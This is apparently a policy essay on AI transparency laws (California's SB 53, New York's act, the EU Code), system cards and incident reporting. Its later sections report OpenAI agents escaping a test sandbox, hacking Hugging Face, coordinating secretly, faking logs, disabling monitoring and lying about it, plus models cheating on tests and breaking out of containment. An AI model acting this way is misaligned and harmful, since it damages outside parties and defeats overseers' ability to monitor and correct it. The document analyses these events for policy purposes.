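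Length also affects how readers feel about a document. Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of an AI model card. The non-experts judged the longer versions less understandable, though such judgments don't prove how well they understood the cards. The short version also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A company that wants to be trusted may therefore have a reason to publish a long document, even if fewer people can follow it. This complicates Governor Newsom's hope that SB 53 will build public trust, because a document may earn trust without informing people.

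Bogucka and colleagues also cite research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand risks better as frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", than as percentages. Anthropic reported its virology result as 0.58 against 0.221. It could have written that the model answered about 58 out of 100 questions correctly and the experts about 22, which would take no more space and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

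In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) rewrote technical descriptions for policymakers. They acknowledged that one rewritten description would be too thin for AI researchers, but thought it gave policymakers enough to ask follow-up questions. This supports publishing separate versions for separate readers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) used a simulated market to test how the share of poor AI systems and the amount sellers had to disclose affected which systems people adopted. That approach suits risks that people can avoid by choosing another product, but people cannot avoid catastrophic risks this way.

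No published experiment appears to have tested whether the public understands a document published under SB 53 or the Code. Researchers could run one cheaply by showing people page 2 of Anthropic's card and asking whether the company thinks a science graduate could use the model to help make a known weapon, and whether the publicly available version would allow it. Until someone does, claims that the public can or can't follow these documents rest on studies of simpler ones.

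### Graders and commentators

People who will never open a system card may still see a developer's transparency score. The best-known scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, co-written by Rishi Bommasani, who also co-wrote California's expert report. The index checks whether developers disclose information on 100 points, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the second edition (May 2024) to 40 in the third (December 2025). In the third edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

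The index measures whether developers disclose information, not whether readers understand it. A developer earns the same point whether it discloses a fact in plain English or in jargon, and the researchers don't ask readers what they learned. The fall in the average score is also hard to interpret because the researchers changed some questions and added companies. This edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline for measuring the law's effects.

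The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader in scope, with a panel of experts giving each company letter grades for how responsibly it behaves. For the 2025 editions, the panel used public documents and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire. Grades are easy to understand, and voters can reasonably rely on experts to read documents they won't read themselves. But if a company leaves something out of both its documents and its answers, the experts may not know it is missing.

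Commentators such as Mowshowitz offer more explanation than a grade does. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his review of Anthropic's November card, quotes the main biology results and gives his opinion of them. He agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have counted as reaching it. In one exercise, participants produced plans with the model's help, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for a previous model. Those numbers are rising, and Mowshowitz doubted that these tests would catch a dangerous jump before it happened.

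This post is useful criticism from someone with no access to Anthropic's data, but it has 37 headings and isn't a summary for beginners. Mowshowitz writes for people who read his last review, so he concentrates on what is new. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his post on OpenAI's card, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that he tried to skip material that looked exactly as one would expect. That is sensible when covering a card every few weeks, but a newcomer who wants to know how dangerous the models already are may find that the basic facts were in a post from the previous spring.

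Graders and commentators mostly work from what developers have chosen to report, so they can catch a weak argument or a missing result but not a false number. Some outside testers can do more. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the virology image test, assessed GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published its own account on 2 December in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards.

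OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs that screen for them. SecureBio found that an early version with the screening switched off rarely refused to help get dangerous DNA past the checks of DNA manufacturers. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused more often. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in the model's training, and the screening still worked.

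A lay reader could follow that story more easily than most of a system card, because it explains what the testers tried, what went wrong and what the company changed. SB 53 required OpenAI only to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SecureBio chose to publish what it found, which it could do only because OpenAI had given it 18 days of access to versions of the model that the public will never see.

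## What the 2026 OpenAI incidents show about how the public learns of risk

A system card covers what a developer found before it released a model. Things also go wrong during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. Both state laws require developers to report some accidents confidentially to a state office. Almost everything the public knows about the July incident came from people neither law required to publish anything.

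### Which incidents developers must report

A frontier developer in California or New York has to report a "critical safety incident". Both acts define it in the same four ways, as does Illinois's SB 315:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
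- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first item unless someone was hurt as a result. According to the California Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some of the categories to actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that governments learn little they wouldn't already know from a law triggered mainly by deaths and massive damage. They want developers to report model theft or loss of control even when no damage results.

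New York's legislature had passed a wider definition in June 2025. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The chapter amendment replaced this definition with California's wording.

The Code uses a different scale, on which the deadline depends on the kind of harm:

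| | California | New York | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate rule |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
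| Yearly summary | From 2027 | From 2028 | None |

The reporting deadlines start at different moments. California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate bill, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a developer to postpone the deadline by putting off a conclusion. Signatories of the Code must report once they reasonably suspect that their model contributed to the harm, and a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is injured.

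The reports can be very short. Section 22757.13 of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved in-house use of a model. New York's law calls for the same four items. A developer could supply them in half a page without saying how long it took to notice the problem or whether it should have seen the problem coming from earlier incidents.

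### The case for secrecy

Neither state lets the public see these reports. California officials can't release them in response to a public records request, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive copies with trade secrets removed. New York exempts the reports from its freedom of information law, even after the office forwards them to another public body.

California's legislature justified this confidentiality, like that of the in-house summaries, on the grounds that disclosure could endanger public safety and hinder the response to an incident. This is a good reason for the first days or weeks. If a model has broken into a computer system through a previously unknown flaw, describing the flaw before someone repairs it would help other attackers. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, and Arnold and Llerena, who want much more reporting, accept that developers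 need clear assurances about it.

These reasons justify delaying incident reports and editing them carefully, but the exemption has no end date. Once the flaw is fixed, a half-page account of what happened seldom endangers anyone. The same act already requires developers who redact a published framework to describe what they removed and why. The legislature could have used this more precise approach for incident reports too, by having the Office of Emergency Services release them on similar terms after a few months. California also requires companies to tell people about data breaches, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, so the state has experience making companies admit security failures in public.

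Arnold and Llerena also support openness by noting that when the OpenAI hack became public, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions. A state office with a handful of specialists can't easily replace these outsiders, who would never have seen the report under SB 53.

The anonymised yearly summaries will do little to make up for this. If California is right that the OpenAI hack wasn't a critical safety incident, the state's first report on AI accidents can leave out the best-known one of the year. New York's office can mention such cases, but its act requires the office only to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders, not to post it online.

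The California Cybersecurity Integration Center says on its reporting page that mandatory reporting is needed to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, but the page links to a portal for submitting reports confidentially.

### Who told the public about the hack

In July 2026 hundreds of agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking ability. They then broke into Hugging Face. The public learned about this, and about related incidents, in stages:

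| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI | In a separate incident, an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face |
| Early August | OpenAI staff at a security conference | The agents had worked together through message boards |
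| 10 August | A California official | The attack fell below the threshold for a report under SB 53 |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups | About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack |
| October | OpenAI | Agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring |

For five days, readers knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

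OpenAI later published much that no law required. It also let METR and Redwood investigate, and their report gave the public its best account of what the agents did. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR also corrected the early explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, concluding that they seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring it. That correction matters to anyone trying to predict what similar agents will do, and making it required access to the agents' records.

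But OpenAI set the terms of that access. It limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Readers of the report could therefore learn much less about the company than about the agents. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the researchers' work but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

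Other incidents took longer to come out. Mission Local reported that Reuters had tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

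KQED asked in July how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to mention it. At that point only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain a model, though Meta has since disclosed some too. The other companies may have had better containment, had poorer monitoring, or chosen not to disclose failures. The public can't tell which when disclosure is voluntary. Perversely, a company that volunteers information also attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, as Arnold and Llerena note. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration's AI framework had no standard for public incident reports, so federal policy was not about to fill the gap.

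### Whether OpenAI owed California a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow was probably right, but the question is closer than that answer suggests. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July.

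The agents would need to have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. At the time, nobody outside the company could tell whether they had tried to hide their actions. They may only have used every available means to finish a task. METR's findings about secret messages and faked logs make deception considerably more likely, but they came out about two weeks after Snow gave his view. If the office reconsidered, it had no duty to tell anyone.

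The deception would also have to fall outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is too narrow to cover the test OpenAI was running, which was designed to find out how well its models could hack assigned targets, not whether they would deceive their own developer or attack an outside company. KQED read the exclusion as covering the test, but Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguably met.

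The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered a hack with limited financial harm too remote from mass death or enormous damage to satisfy it easily. The act's text can be used to argue the opposite. Its list of catastrophic conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. Only the scale was missing, and the fourth category requires evidence of increased risk, not a catastrophe itself. A court might still want evidence connecting this attack to a far larger one.

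A developer has to settle all these points before it knows whether to report, which may take a full investigation. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that this order is wrong, because the purpose of an early report is to start the investigation.

The October disclosure comes closer to meeting the definition. Those agents were working inside the company, not undergoing an evaluation, and ABC News reported that one of them falsely denied having weakened the monitoring. OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. If the behaviour was benign, it may not have raised catastrophic risk.

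No public record shows that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53 about either event. It told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face event. Those authorities may have included California's, but the confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from checking. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

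Even if OpenAI had been required to file a report and had filed it on time, the public would have learned nothing from it directly. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that the state require developers to monitor models for break-ins during training and evaluation. Such monitoring might prevent some attacks, but the public wouldn't hear about the ones it failed to prevent unless the state also changed the reporting rules.

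### What OpenAI had told readers beforehand

OpenAI's published documents contained a partial warning. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the "High" cybersecurity rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, so people could learn of it without opening the system card. An attentive specialist could have combined the rating with the card's admissions about monitoring and autonomy, and worried about a model skilled at hacking that nobody was watching in real time.

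Readers could not have learned from the rating or the admissions that OpenAI ran hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, or what would stop an agent that got out. The attack also involved a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. SB 53 requires no transparency report until release, so even someone who had read every published page would have known nothing about that model. The warning signs outside OpenAI's documents were at least as clear. METR had reported a few months earlier that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, often flagrantly. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had broken out of an isolated system when a researcher asked it to, and had then gone further than asked.

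After the attack, readers had even more reason to want OpenAI's assessment of how it might lose control of a model. In September, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments covering this danger but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, OpenAI omitted the assessment that the summer's incidents had made most relevant.

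### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community.

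Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". The company had assured people that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, but he argues that it knew the environment was flawed and that, in the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. OpenAI has said that it realised what had happened only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, which Bonta cites as evidence that its monitoring was poor.

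According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it hadn't given the public. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. The two counts may not measure the same thing, since an agent can slip out of control briefly without doing harm, but the difference is large enough to show how selective a voluntary record might be. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

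The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53, but the case could still involve the act because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over practices that violate other laws. One allegation, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, resembles a violation of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but the introduction doesn't identify the policies as such a framework. Boone's account of the suit mentions two OpenAI publications that Bonta cites, neither of which is a framework or a transparency report. One is the company's disclosure about the disabled monitoring, and the other is a research report finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

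Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, but he is asking the court to change how OpenAI operates. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. It also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the unfair competition law, he can challenge a wider range of assurances without proving that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

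OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. OpenAI's objection is partly fair, because other developers have had similar incidents and OpenAI's disclosures made it easier to sue. But a company can publish a lot and still withhold what an investigator asks for, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI did so.

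### How the incidents bear on each view

The lawsuit supports the central idea of the record view, that a company's public statements can be used to hold it to account. Bonta is treating OpenAI's assurances about its test environments much like binding commitments. He may not need SB 53 to do so, because the unfair competition law covered misleading statements in both blog posts and safety frameworks long before 2026. The Midas Project's September complaint is a better test of what SB 53 adds, because it concerns documents that OpenAI had specifically committed to publish.

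In 2026, California's incident reporting fell short of what the evidence view calls for. Bommasani and colleagues had wanted incident reports to help governments learn about risks early, but the state's reporting office decided that the attack didn't qualify, and the attorney general had to issue subpoenas to find out how often such incidents happened. Officials may have learned more from confidential summaries of in-house risk, but if so, Bonta's frustration suggests that he still didn't learn enough. METR's investigation shows that the underlying idea is sound. OpenAI voluntarily gave specialists access to its records, and they learned things that nobody could have read in a system card.

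Those who think SB 53 promised an informed public have the strongest grounds for complaint. The legislature declared that the public needed to be alerted to serious risks, but when one partly materialised, the act required no one to alert them. Defenders of the act can fairly answer that people did find out, through journalists, researchers and a public hearing, much as they find out about a state's finances. But that process began when the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion and chose to announce it. Hugging Face is a technology company with the skill to detect an attack by AI agents, while a hospital or a small business might not have known there was anything to report.
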